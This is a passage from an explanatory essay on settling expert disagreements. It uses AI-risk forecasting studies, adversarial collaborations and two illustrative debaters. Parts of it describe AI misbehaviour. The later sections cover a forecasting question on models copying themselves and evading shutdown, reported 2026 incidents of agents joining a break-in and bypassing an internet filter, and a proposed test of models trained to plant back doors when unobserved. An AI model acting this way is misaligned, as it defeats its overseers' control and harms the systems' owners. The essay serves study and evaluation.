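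The drop is modest, from around 85 to around 75 among people who believed a conspiracy theory, so the typical participant still believed it. The researchers varied the label and the tone but tailored every conversation to the participant, so the experiment can't show how much of the drop came from answering a person's own reasons and how much any competent list of facts would have produced.

Neither study shows that experts would change their minds. The posters on ChangeMyView had volunteered to have their views challenged, and nobody's career depended on the result. The experiment's participants were members of the public who disagreed with most experts, so the language model could draw on a lot of evidence that many of them had probably never seen. Ruth and Anton already know most of each other's evidence, and there is no expert consensus for either to cite. If Koçak and colleagues are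 right, the two also agree on most of the present facts, the kind of information the model was so good at supplying.

To test these methods directly, researchers could recruit pairs of experts who already know each other's positions. In half the pairs, chosen at random, each expert would have to answer the other's stated reasons, while the remaining pairs would argue as they normally do. All the experts would record their probabilities before and after. If the первый group's probabilities changed no more than the second's, the methods in this section might still help people understand each other, but nobody should recommend them as a way to change an expert's mind.

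## How to choose forecasts that would change both sides' minds

Ruth and Anton's double crux is whether an AI system could hide a dangerous goal from competent testers. With no deadline or judge, they could argue for years about whether that question has been settled. A forecasting question avoids this by specifying an event, a deadline and a judge who decides whether the event has happened. But most forecasting questions would still leave either Ruth's or Anton's view unchanged, whatever the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has asked real opponents in the AI dispute to look for better questions and has calculated how useful each one was.

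### The 2022 persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were superforecasters, generalists who had predicted accurately in earlier tournaments, and the rest were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, so participants had a reason to try to change each other's minds.

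AI experts and superforecasters did not persuade each other much. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years, which made the gap harder to explain. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments about extinction. Others thought the experts spent too much time with people who already agreed with them.

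### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

To test these suspicions, the Institute ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023, which the journal *Risk Analysis* published in December 2025. For the sceptical side, Rosenberg and colleagues picked eleven tournament participants, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and had explained their reasoning well. For the concerned side, they looked for eleven people likely to put the risk above 10%. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Because they chose the two groups for disagreeing, the results don't show how common either view is.

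The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with one opponent. The two summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes together. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls. The groups also argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone turned combative. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

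The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after | Concerned, before | Concerned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
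| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

Anton and Ruth borrowed their figures, 0.12% and 20%, from the final medians. Measured in odds, the concerned group's median was about 333 times the sceptical group's at the start and about 208 times at the end.

Little of even this small movement came from the arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected, or seemed likely to regulate it. GPT-4 had just come out, and these changes would probably have happened without the study. Only some of the changes clearly came from the discussions. For example, one concerned participant came to think it more likely that AI could take over without promptly killing everyone.

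Two sceptics reconsidered their forecasts without being offered any new facts about AI. One doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher. The other had started at one in a hundred million, and asked on a call how likely that figure was to change over the next seven years. The answer was about 50%, and any change would almost certainly be upwards. The sceptic then realised that the figure must already be too low.

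Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the gap. The groups might not have engaged with each other's arguments, or they might disagree about what will happen by 2030, about what will happen later, or about questions much broader than AI.

### Whether they understood each other

At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and sceptics and concerned participants gave largely the same answers. For the sceptical side, both groups wrote that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing every human is difficult, and that the arguments for the risk are mostly theoretical. For the concerned side, both included fast progress and the difficulty of alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend).

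A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case left out that group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right. This is the main reply to the sceptics' own leading argument, which it mirrors.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right, because they didn't ask whether participants felt understood, and some said unprompted that they didn't. They also didn't use the harder test of asking people to predict an opponent's answer to a new question, and the concerned participants put in far fewer hours than the other side. Still, it is hard to explain why eight weeks of paid listening did so little if the two sides merely needed to hear each other out.

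### How much a forecast is worth

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that each person answered in about ten minutes, and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants gave the probability of the event and the probability of catastrophe if it happened.

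To rank the questions, Rosenberg and colleagues used two measures. "Value of information" (VOI) is how much one person expects to learn from the answer. Let U be the catastrophe and C the event in the question. The measure rests on a standard way of comparing two probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. VOI is the average divergence between the person's new probability and her old one, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

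VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U if not C), P(U))

An example from Rosenberg and colleagues happens to fit Ruth, who gives catastrophe 20%. Suppose she gives a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and that this would raise her to 28%. If it doesn't happen, she must fall to 15.7%, because the two outcomes have to average 20%. With logarithms to base 10, her VOI is:

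0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 ≈ 0.0045

The number means little alone, so the researchers divide it by the VOI of a perfect question, one that would tell her for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. For someone at 20%, a perfect question has a VOI of about 0.217, so this question is worth 2.08% of a perfect one. That would have put it among the better questions for the concerned group. Because VOI uses logarithms, a move from 0.1% to 0.2% counts for more than it would if the researchers had subtracted percentages, which matters when half the participants are close to zero.

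A question can teach one person a lot and still push two people further apart. "Value of discrimination" (VOD) is the expected fall in disagreement between two people. The researchers measure disagreement, D, by adding the divergences in both directions, which simplifies to:

D = (a − b) × log(odds of a / odds of b)

Here a and b are the two people's probabilities. D therefore combines the gap in percentage points with the ratio of the odds, the two quantities that behaved so differently when Ruth and Anton updated on the same evidence. VOD compares D now with its expected value once the answer is known:

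VOD = D now − (P(C) × D if C + P(not C) × D if not C)

The two people usually disagree about P(C), so the researchers take the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. A positive VOD means the two people expect to end up closer together, and a negative one means they expect to end up further apart.

### The best question they found

The question that did most to bring opponents together was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar project would conclude that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". METR, formerly called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. One of two versions of this question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next most successful question was best for only seven pairs.

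The median pair were Blake and Yael (both aliases). Blake put the chance of a positive finding at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%, which makes the compromise about 22%. The last column is calculated from the formula.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 0.696 |
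| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 0.401 |

The expected disagreement is 0.22 × 0.696 + 0.78 × 0.401, or about 0.466, which is 5.35% below the present 0.493. Rosenberg and colleagues convert this to a fall of 1.22 percentage points by taking 5.35% of the 22.7-point gap. Weighting the percentage-point gaps by the same probabilities instead gives a fall of about 1.04 points. Either way, the most successful question in the study would leave Blake and Yael nearly as far apart as before.

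The table also shows that resolving a crux can widen a disagreement. If METR finds the abilities, Blake hardly moves and Yael moves further away from him. The gap narrows only if METR doesn't find them and Yael becomes a little less worried. Yael doesn't expect the gap to narrow, because under her own 31.5% probability of a positive finding, her forecasts after the two outcomes must average out to her current one. The expected narrowing comes from Blake, who thinks a positive finding is less likely than she does and so expects her to be reassured.

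Answering a question brings two people closer to agreement when they agree about what each answer would mean but expect different answers. Ruth and Anton's crux about hidden goals comes much closer to this. With the figures they wrote down, the same formula gives an expected fall in disagreement of about 84%. Those figures are invented, and an eight-week search among real people found nothing like them.

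### Why it closed only about 5% of the gap

Arithmetic limits how much sceptics can expect to change their minds. A sceptic who assigns a probability of 0.1% can't consistently expect a better than 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Unless sceptics are badly surprised, nearly all the movement has to come from the other side.

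The deadline also matters, because seven years of AI news can reveal only so much about the seventy years that follow, and many sceptics expected the dangerous period to come even later than that. Opponents may also imagine different events when they read the same question. Someone who expects dangerous AI will picture a system that resists powerful governments, while someone who doesn't will picture an event that only technically satisfies the wording.

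The researchers add that if a single question could remove a large disagreement, the two sides would already disagree less, but this is less convincing. In one of their own illustrations, a person at 1% and a person at 40% agree that explosive economic growth would mean disaster, and differ only about whether it will come. Learning whether it will come would remove more than 99% of their disagreement. Such questions are possible, but this group didn't find one. The researchers also never asked how people would respond to several surprising events together, which might move them much further than any one event.

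### Why each side's best questions differed

The two groups had almost no uncertainties in common. These were the most informative questions for each, with the median percentage of a perfect question's value:

| Concerned group | Value | Sceptics | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers say their estimate of the risk has halved | 2.43% | The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 1.15% |
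| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2.04% | Top superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 0.45% |
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 1.35% | An AI intentionally swings a democratic election | 0.03% |

The sceptics thought that killing everyone would be very hard, so they wanted to know whether any technology could do it. The concerned group assumed that a sufficiently capable AI could, and wanted to know whether anyone would learn to align it. Evidence on one group's question would therefore not address the other's.

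Each group's top question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably assuming that if people whose judgment they trusted had moved by 2030, something persuasive must have happened, rather than promising to follow their friends. They made no such assumption about the other side. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said the result wouldn't affect them at all. For the median pair on that question, learning the answer would increase expected disagreement by about 10%, because the most likely outcome is that the researchers stay worried, which would make the concerned participant slightly more worried and leave the sceptic's view unchanged.

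The answers to several questions that are popular in public debate would not change the mind of the median member of either group. Examples include whether American economic growth would average 4% a year, whether AI would become a partisan issue, and whether the government would require AI testing before release. Ruth and Anton could argue about any of these for a long time without either having a reason to change their mind.

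### Choosing and wording a question

Ruth and Anton can make the same calculation before they commit to a question. Each privately writes down a current probability of catastrophe, the probability of the event, and the probability of catastrophe if it happens. These three fix the fourth:

P(U if not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U if C)) / (1 − P(C))

If the result is negative, the figures contradict each other and need rechecking. The researchers asked people to revise figures that failed this check, but six of the study's 647 sets either still failed after revision or came from people who declined to revise.

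They should then swap their probabilities for the event and see how much each would learn if the other's were right. Rosenberg and colleagues tried this. The METR question ranked eighth for the sceptics under their own probabilities but second under the concerned group's, because the concerned group thought the sceptics were much more likely to be surprised. A question that rises this much in the ranking is a good candidate for a bet.

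The study also shows that a question about an important topic can fail because of its wording. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, yet both gave zero value to a question about whether four peer-reviewed papers would demonstrate it. One concerned participant thought this was too easy to show, a sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show it, and another participant said everything depended on who was judging. The choice of judge can also make a question less useful to one side. Both groups gave a 5% chance that a panel would recognise an in-principle solution to alignment by 2030. That verdict would have brought the median concerned participant down to 2%, but it wouldn't have moved the sceptics, perhaps because the concerned side would pick the panel.

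First answers are unreliable. Concerned participants were asked how likely catastrophe would be if AI caused two escalating disasters. Their median answer was 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% after an hour, which was below the probability they had started with. Some may have concluded that a frightening disaster would make governments act. Several concerned participants also said that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, then lowered them when governments began to take an interest. People evidently don't predict their own reactions very well, so it makes sense to repeat the exercise after a week.

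The best question for a group may be a poor one for a particular pair. The METR question would remove 5% of the disagreement between Blake and Yael but 23% of that between Flint and Riley, because Flint put the probability of a positive finding at 1% and Riley put it at 55%. It would leave some pairs' disagreement unchanged and increase it for a few. The study had only eleven people on each side, so most of the rankings could have been different with other participants. Ruth and Anton should treat the study's list as a source of ideas and calculate how much each question would reduce their own disagreement.

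### What they expected after 2030

The two groups agreed about more of the distant future than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of thought, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Both groups also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The sceptics gave these a 30% chance in total, and the concerned group gave 40%.

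The two groups placed the danger at different times. The concerned group put 35% on one of these outcomes occurring before 2100 and 4% on the nine centuries after. The sceptics put 7.6% on one occurring before 2100, 12% on the following century and 20% on the eight centuries after that. (These are medians of separate answers, so they don't add up exactly.) The concerned group's median estimate of the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics explained that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to deploy powerful systems widely.

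Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that long-term expectations drive the disagreement. It shows that the sceptics aren't complacent, and several of them said that even a 1% risk would be far too high. But the two sides' figures are closer partly because the question is broader. The sceptics' 30% includes outcomes such as AI making people miserable in the year 2600, which would require different precautions from everybody dying in 2050.

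One long-range question was more informative to the concerned group than any that resolved by 2030. The question was whether world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median forecast was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%, and the two groups' forecasts didn't overlap. Yet across both groups, ten people said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Some would take it to mean that dangerously powerful AI had arrived, and others that people had managed to control it. People who debate whether explosive growth is coming have usually not discussed what it would imply about the risk of catastrophe.

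### Disagreements that go beyond AI

The last explanation is that the two groups had different general habits of reasoning. The sceptics tended to start by observing that the world changes slowly and that long chains of specific events seldom occur in full. The concerned group tended to start by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the more extraordinary claim is that AI will wipe out humans, who have survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that humans will go on living safely beside something more intelligent.

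The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that this is a difference in worldview only if the group reasons the same way about other subjects, and that it could be special pleading if they do it only for AI. Another suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because people who predict a break from precedent have to explain what will cause it, while those who expect the future to follow precedent can point to the past.

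These objections seem fair. The evidence for this explanation consists mainly of what participants wrote about AI and whom they trusted on it. To test it better, the researchers would have to give the same participants an unrelated dispute and see whether they divide the same way. The researchers say they would like to do this.

### When the forecasts came due

Supporters of forecasting often hope that events will eventually settle disagreements that argument can't. By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares them with the predictions.

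On AI, everyone was too cautious, and the superforecasters were more so. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. These are the average probabilities that the groups had given to this and to the scores that language models reached on three standard tests:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
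|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts as forecasters of AI. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65. They plainly weren't, because they all stemmed from AI improving faster than people expected. The true combined ratio is well below 65, though it still favours the experts.

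Over all 38 questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology. For instance, the median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend.

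The Institute also checked whether the more accurate participants held different views about long-term risk, and found correlations close to zero. The scores so far are therefore almost no help in deciding which camp to trust about 2100.

### One event and two forecasters

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky had also estimated the probability that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano expected AI to advance more smoothly than Yudkowsky did, and they looked for a near-term event on which their views differed. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano put the probability of an AI reaching gold level by the 2025 contest below 8%, and reported that Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

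If the figures are taken as exactly 8% and 16%, the likelihood ratio is 0.16 / 0.08, or 2, in Yudkowsky's favour. An onlooker who had trusted the two men's views of AI progress equally should now favour Yudkowsky's by two to one, or 67%. If no AI had reached gold, the ratio would have been only 0.92 / 0.84 in Christiano's favour, because both men thought gold unlikely. The onlooker's trust in Christiano's view would then have risen from 50% to about 52%.

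A ratio of 2 is a modest result for more than three years of waiting, and it applies to the forecasters' views of AI progress, not to the risk of catastrophe. To update his estimate of that risk, Anton would have to judge how much more probable an early gold medal is in a world heading for catastrophe than in a safe one. If he judged it twice as probable, his estimate would rise from 0.12% to 0.24%.

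### The METR question after the incidents of 2026

The question about dangerous autonomous abilities runs until the end of 2030 and appears to still be open. The events of 2026 have made its wording matter much more in practice.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, the group named in the question, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a filter on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot.

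A positive answer requires an evaluator to conclude that leading models can acquire resources, devise a way to copy themselves, and evade deactivation, in real conditions or a close simulation. The break-in is relevant to acquiring resources, since the agents gained access to systems that weren't theirs. But passing messages to other agents isn't the same as devising a way to copy oneself. Neither incident establishes that a model can evade deactivation, because OpenAI moved to contain the agents in July and stopped the run in September. The reports also describe what agents did on particular occasions, while a positive answer requires a general finding.

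They come closer to satisfying another question from the study, on whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it showed "power-seeking behavior". Rosenberg and colleagues included autonomous hacking and attempts to get around the developers' restrictions in that term. A judge would have to decide whether hacking is autonomous when it develops from a hacking test, and whether stopping a training run counts as disabling the system. The median sceptic put the probability of a yes at 5%, and the median concerned participant put it at 30%. But a yes would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from AI only to 0.20%.

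Participants' comments from 2023 suggest how each side might interpret the incidents. Blake said his probability for the METR question would be "far, far lower" if it required a model to do these things unprompted in the wild, so a real break-in should impress him more than a laboratory result. Ume, a concerned participant, had a forecast that would have fallen from 60% to 3% after a positive finding, because Ume thought a truly dangerous system wouldn't reveal its abilities to testers. Anton can say that the company caught the fault and contained it. Ruth can answer that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Neither Anton nor Ruth wrote down beforehand what such an incident would mean, so each can interpret it to fit the view they already had.

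### Similar dates for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match or exceed people across a very wide range of work. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported the latest answers from a panel it surveys repeatedly. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it does arrive by then, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

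The two groups now give similar dates for AGI, with the superforecasters' slightly earlier, but they may still disagree about risk. The 22 people in the 2023 study also nearly agreed about powerful AI. The two sides put its chance of arriving by 2100 at 90% and 88%, yet their forecasts of catastrophe remained far apart. A date for AGI doesn't tell us whether it will have dangerous goals, whether it could kill everyone, or how well people would respond. To find out whether the two groups have come closer on risk, the Institute would need to ask the same panel for the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2050, and if it doesn't.

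## How to design a test together with an opponent

People who choose forecasting questions have to wait for events to provide evidence, and the 22-person AI risk study found few events that would have brought opponents closer. Ruth and Anton could produce some evidence themselves by designing and reporting an experiment together, which researchers call an adversarial collaboration. More often, one researcher publishes a finding, an opponent publishes a criticism, and the first researcher publishes a reply. Both can easily end up restating their positions, with several months between responses.

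### The procedure

1. Each side writes down what it expects to happen and how confident it is. Otherwise both can claim afterwards that they expected the result.
2. The two sides agree on what to measure. This stops either from picking the measure most likely to favour it, and stops the loser from rejecting the measure later.
3. They appoint an arbiter whom both trust. Without one, a quarrel over the design can end the project.
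4. They register, in a dated document that others can read, what each possible result would mean for each view. This makes it harder to reinterpret the result once it is known.
5. People with no stake in the outcome run the test and analyse the data, so that small technical choices don't all lean the same way.
6. They publish whatever happens, and each side states what it still disputes. This prevents a disappointed side from burying the study, and prevents the joint report from hiding a disagreement behind vague wording.

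Much of the practical advice comes from *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), a survey and interview study of people who had taken part in these projects. Participants recommended a written agreement before the work starts, "almost as a contract". Arbiters described pausing heated meetings and negotiating with the two sides in separate email threads. One arbiter chose not to learn which experimental condition was which until she had run the analysis and written up the results.

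The fourth step is easy to skip because people who have agreed on a measure tend to assume they will agree about the result. Suppose two managers disagree about whether a new shift pattern will reduce sick leave, and after a year sick leave has fallen by 3%. The manager who wanted the new pattern says it worked, and the other says 3% is too small to matter. If they had agreed beforehand that a fall of less than 5% would count as no effect, they could argue only about whether 5% was a sensible figure.

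It also helps to record how much a prediction matters to the view behind it. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* (Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration in which supporters of three theories registered a prediction for every experiment, along with their confidence in it. A theory may not clearly predict the result of an experiment that a rival proposed, so its supporters have to add assumptions to get a prediction. Registering low confidence shows in advance that a failure would do the theory little damage, and supporters who register high confidence can't easily dismiss the test as peripheral if their prediction fails.

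### Forty-four measures of rigidity

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether conservatives hold their beliefs more rigidly than liberals. Some think so, some think the two groups are about equally rigid, and others think people at both extremes are more rigid than people in the middle. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) brought together researchers who had published in support of each position.

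The team started by listing 44 measures of rigidity from the literature. Each adversary rated all of them separately, noting for instance whether a measure also measured ideology, and then they met to compare ratings. The only measure they all accepted was how far people change a belief when they see evidence about it. If the team had used any of the other 43, at least one adversary would have had a ready reason to dismiss the results.

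To choose the test statements, they tried out 26 pairs of political statements on about 2,000 people and kept pairs in which the two statements appealed to opposite sides and which every adversary thought fair. One pair consisted of the statements that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. In the two main studies, 6,181 people rated the accuracy of such statements from 0 to 100, read evidence in favour of them, and rated them again. A moderator who had played no part in the design ran the analyses.

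Both groups moved towards the evidence, and conservatives moved slightly less. Conservatives moved an average of 17.7 points and liberals 20.4 in the first study, and 12.8 and 14.7 in the second. The difference depended on how conservatism was measured. People who called themselves more conservative changed their beliefs a little less, but people with more conservative attitudes to particular issues, such as abortion, showed no reliable difference. People who placed themselves further from the centre also changed their beliefs slightly less.

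The adversaries agreed on the size and direction of all these effects. They also acknowledged that someone who believes conservatives are more rigid could take the results as reasonably strong support, and so could someone who believes the two sides are equally rigid. They had deliberately not fixed how large a difference would have to be to count, because they thought any cut-off would be arbitrary and planned to interpret the results together. This was defensible, since earlier research offered no obvious figure, but it left them in the same position as the two managers. They did narrow the dispute, and now agree that the general effect is tiny on the one measure they all trust. They recommend studying when people are rigid instead of which side is more rigid.

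### Two theories of consciousness

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) fixed the criteria in advance in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. According to global neuronal workspace theory, we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's capacity to influence itself, and the theory's supporters think the right kind of network lies mainly at the back of the brain.

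Supporters of the workspace theory and the integrated information theory helped design the experiment and register what would count as a pass or a failure. Neutral teams then used three methods to record the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images, such as faces and letters, shown for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Workspace supporters predicted a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information supporters predicted that activity at the back of the brain would last as long as the image did, with sustained synchrony between areas there.

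Each camp got some predictions right. For example, some electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that lasted as long as the image was shown. But none of the 655 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex recorded both bursts at the predicted times, and the researchers did not find the predicted sustained synchrony.

The integrated information camp conceded that the synchrony result didn't support its prediction. It suggested the likely cause was a shortage of electrodes in the early visual areas, which had only 12, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. It also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies, and complained that the analysts had included electrodes that the registered plan would have left out. Ferrante and colleagues had relaxed that rule because they had so few electrodes, and they report that the stricter rule gave similar results. Robinson and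 colleagues' rules would have helped here, because they require both laboratories and all three theory leaders to agree to any change, and the teams to document it.

Supporters of workspace theory replied in *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace...’* that several of the analyses confirm key predictions of the theory, including a burst of brain activity between 200 and 800 milliseconds after an image appears. But the registered window was only 300 to 500 milliseconds, and the theory's clearest failure concerned the moment the image vanished.

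So registration didn't prevent reinterpretation, but it let other people see it. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, published the plan four months before the team presented its results, so anyone can compare a camp's reply with what it had signed. The complaint about electrodes is reasonable, but it would have been stronger if made earlier. The electrodes were in epilepsy patients, whose doctors place them for medical reasons, so everyone could have foreseen gaps. The camps could have registered how many electrodes in each area would be enough for a failed prediction to count.

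Ferrante and colleagues printed their own interpretation alongside one from each camp and declined to give a verdict. The reception was also mixed. The New York Times (2025) reported that 124 experts had signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, and that those who wrote it thought the experiment hadn't tested the theory's fundamental claims. Hakwan Lau, who helped write the letter, saw no sign that the results had affected either theory. The neuroscientist Anil Seth praised the study, which had taken seven years, but thought the best hope was that "other people may change their minds". Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have since set out a test of the same theories in monkeys and mice, in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. The integrated information camp says that recordings from monkeys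 may help settle whether the missing electrodes were to blame.

### Whether the participants change their minds

Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people from 18 collaborations, and 29 people from 13 of them replied. Roughly ten (34%) reported that beliefs had changed, seven (24%) reported that they hadn't, and twelve (41%) gave an answer too complicated to classify either way. The question was whether either side's beliefs had changed, so the 34% includes people who thought that mainly their opponent's had.

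Nobody who replied said that the results favoured the opponent's view more than their own, and five people complained that their opponent hadn't changed their view enough. If each project had produced a winner and a loser who were equally likely to reply, about half the adversaries who replied would have reported losing. Perhaps the results were mixed. One arbiter of several collaborations said they tended to show that both sides had been exaggerating. Or perhaps the losers didn't reply, or didn't think they had lost.

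All 29 respondents came from projects that had been published or were close to publication. Isch and colleagues knew of one collaboration that had broken down, but nobody from it replied, and others probably collapsed without leaving a public trace. Leaving out failed collaborations can inflate the success rate. Suppose twenty pairs start a collaboration and ten give up when early results embarrass one side. If four of the remaining ten report a change of mind, a survey of finishers will show a 40% success rate, but the rate among all the pairs that started is 20%. Nonresponse adds more uncertainty, because the share of the 87 reporting a change could be anywhere from 11% to 78%, depending on how the 58 who didn't reply would have answered.

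The same bias affects the positive findings. Most participants reported little or no conflict, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, although nine of those would do so only under the right circumstances. People who had a bad experience were less likely to finish and so less likely to be asked.

*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes two camps that disagreed about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display even more when the faces belong to a group that is also a minority in the viewer's own community. Language models extracted the competing claims, organised them to clarify the central disagreements, and drafted some experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two preregistered experiments, which varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the participants' communities.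 People did overestimate the minority share, and they overestimated it more when the group was also a minority in their own community. After the camps saw the results, their confidence in the key hypotheses converged.

Mellers and colleagues didn't compare this collaboration with one that had no AI, so we don't know how much the language models contributed. The convergence may have resulted more from the question, which was narrow enough for one kind of experiment to answer. Tetlock and Clark worked on this project as well as the survey and the rigidity study, and both have promoted the method for years, so evidence from people with less invested in it would help. Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI tool could act as an impartial observer. Ruth could hardly accept one in that role, since she and Anton disagree about whether AI systems can hide their goals, but she could let it draft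 a list of claims for both of them to check.

### A test for Ruth and Anton

Their crux is whether an AI system could keep a dangerous goal hidden from competent testers through repeated rounds of repair. An ordinary safety test wouldn't settle this, because Ruth thinks an unsafe model would pass as often as a safe one. They can instead have somebody deliberately give a model a bad goal, so that at least one person knows what the testers should find.

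Ruth and Anton agree to measure whether a model leaves back doors, which are deliberate weaknesses that would let an intruder into a piece of software. A neutral laboratory makes 40 copies of a current model. It trains 20 of them to leave back doors in the software they write whenever it appears that nobody is checking, and gives the other 20 similar but harmless training. Ruth designs the harmful training and Anton picks the testers, so neither can later say that the other made that part too easy.

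The testers don't know which copies are which. In each of three rounds, they examine all 40 and retrain any they suspect. After the third round, they clear or reject each copy. The laboratory then gives every cleared copy 200 programming jobs taken from real customer requests, on isolated computers, and counts the copies that still leave back doors.

The testers fail if they clear five or more copies that still leave back doors, and pass if they clear four or fewer. The test is void if fewer than 18 of the 20 harmful copies leave back doors before the repairs begin, because then the harmful training hasn't worked. It is also void if the testers clear fewer than 16 of the harmless copies, because without this rule they could pass by rejecting everything.

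Ruth and Anton agree that a failure has a 60% chance if future systems will be able to hide dangerous goals, and a 5% chance if they won't. A failure therefore has a likelihood ratio of 12 and a pass has one of 0.40 / 0.95, or about 0.42. If the result affects their views on catastrophe only through the crux, their earlier figures give the following (all of them invented):

| | Ruth | Anton |
|---|---|---|
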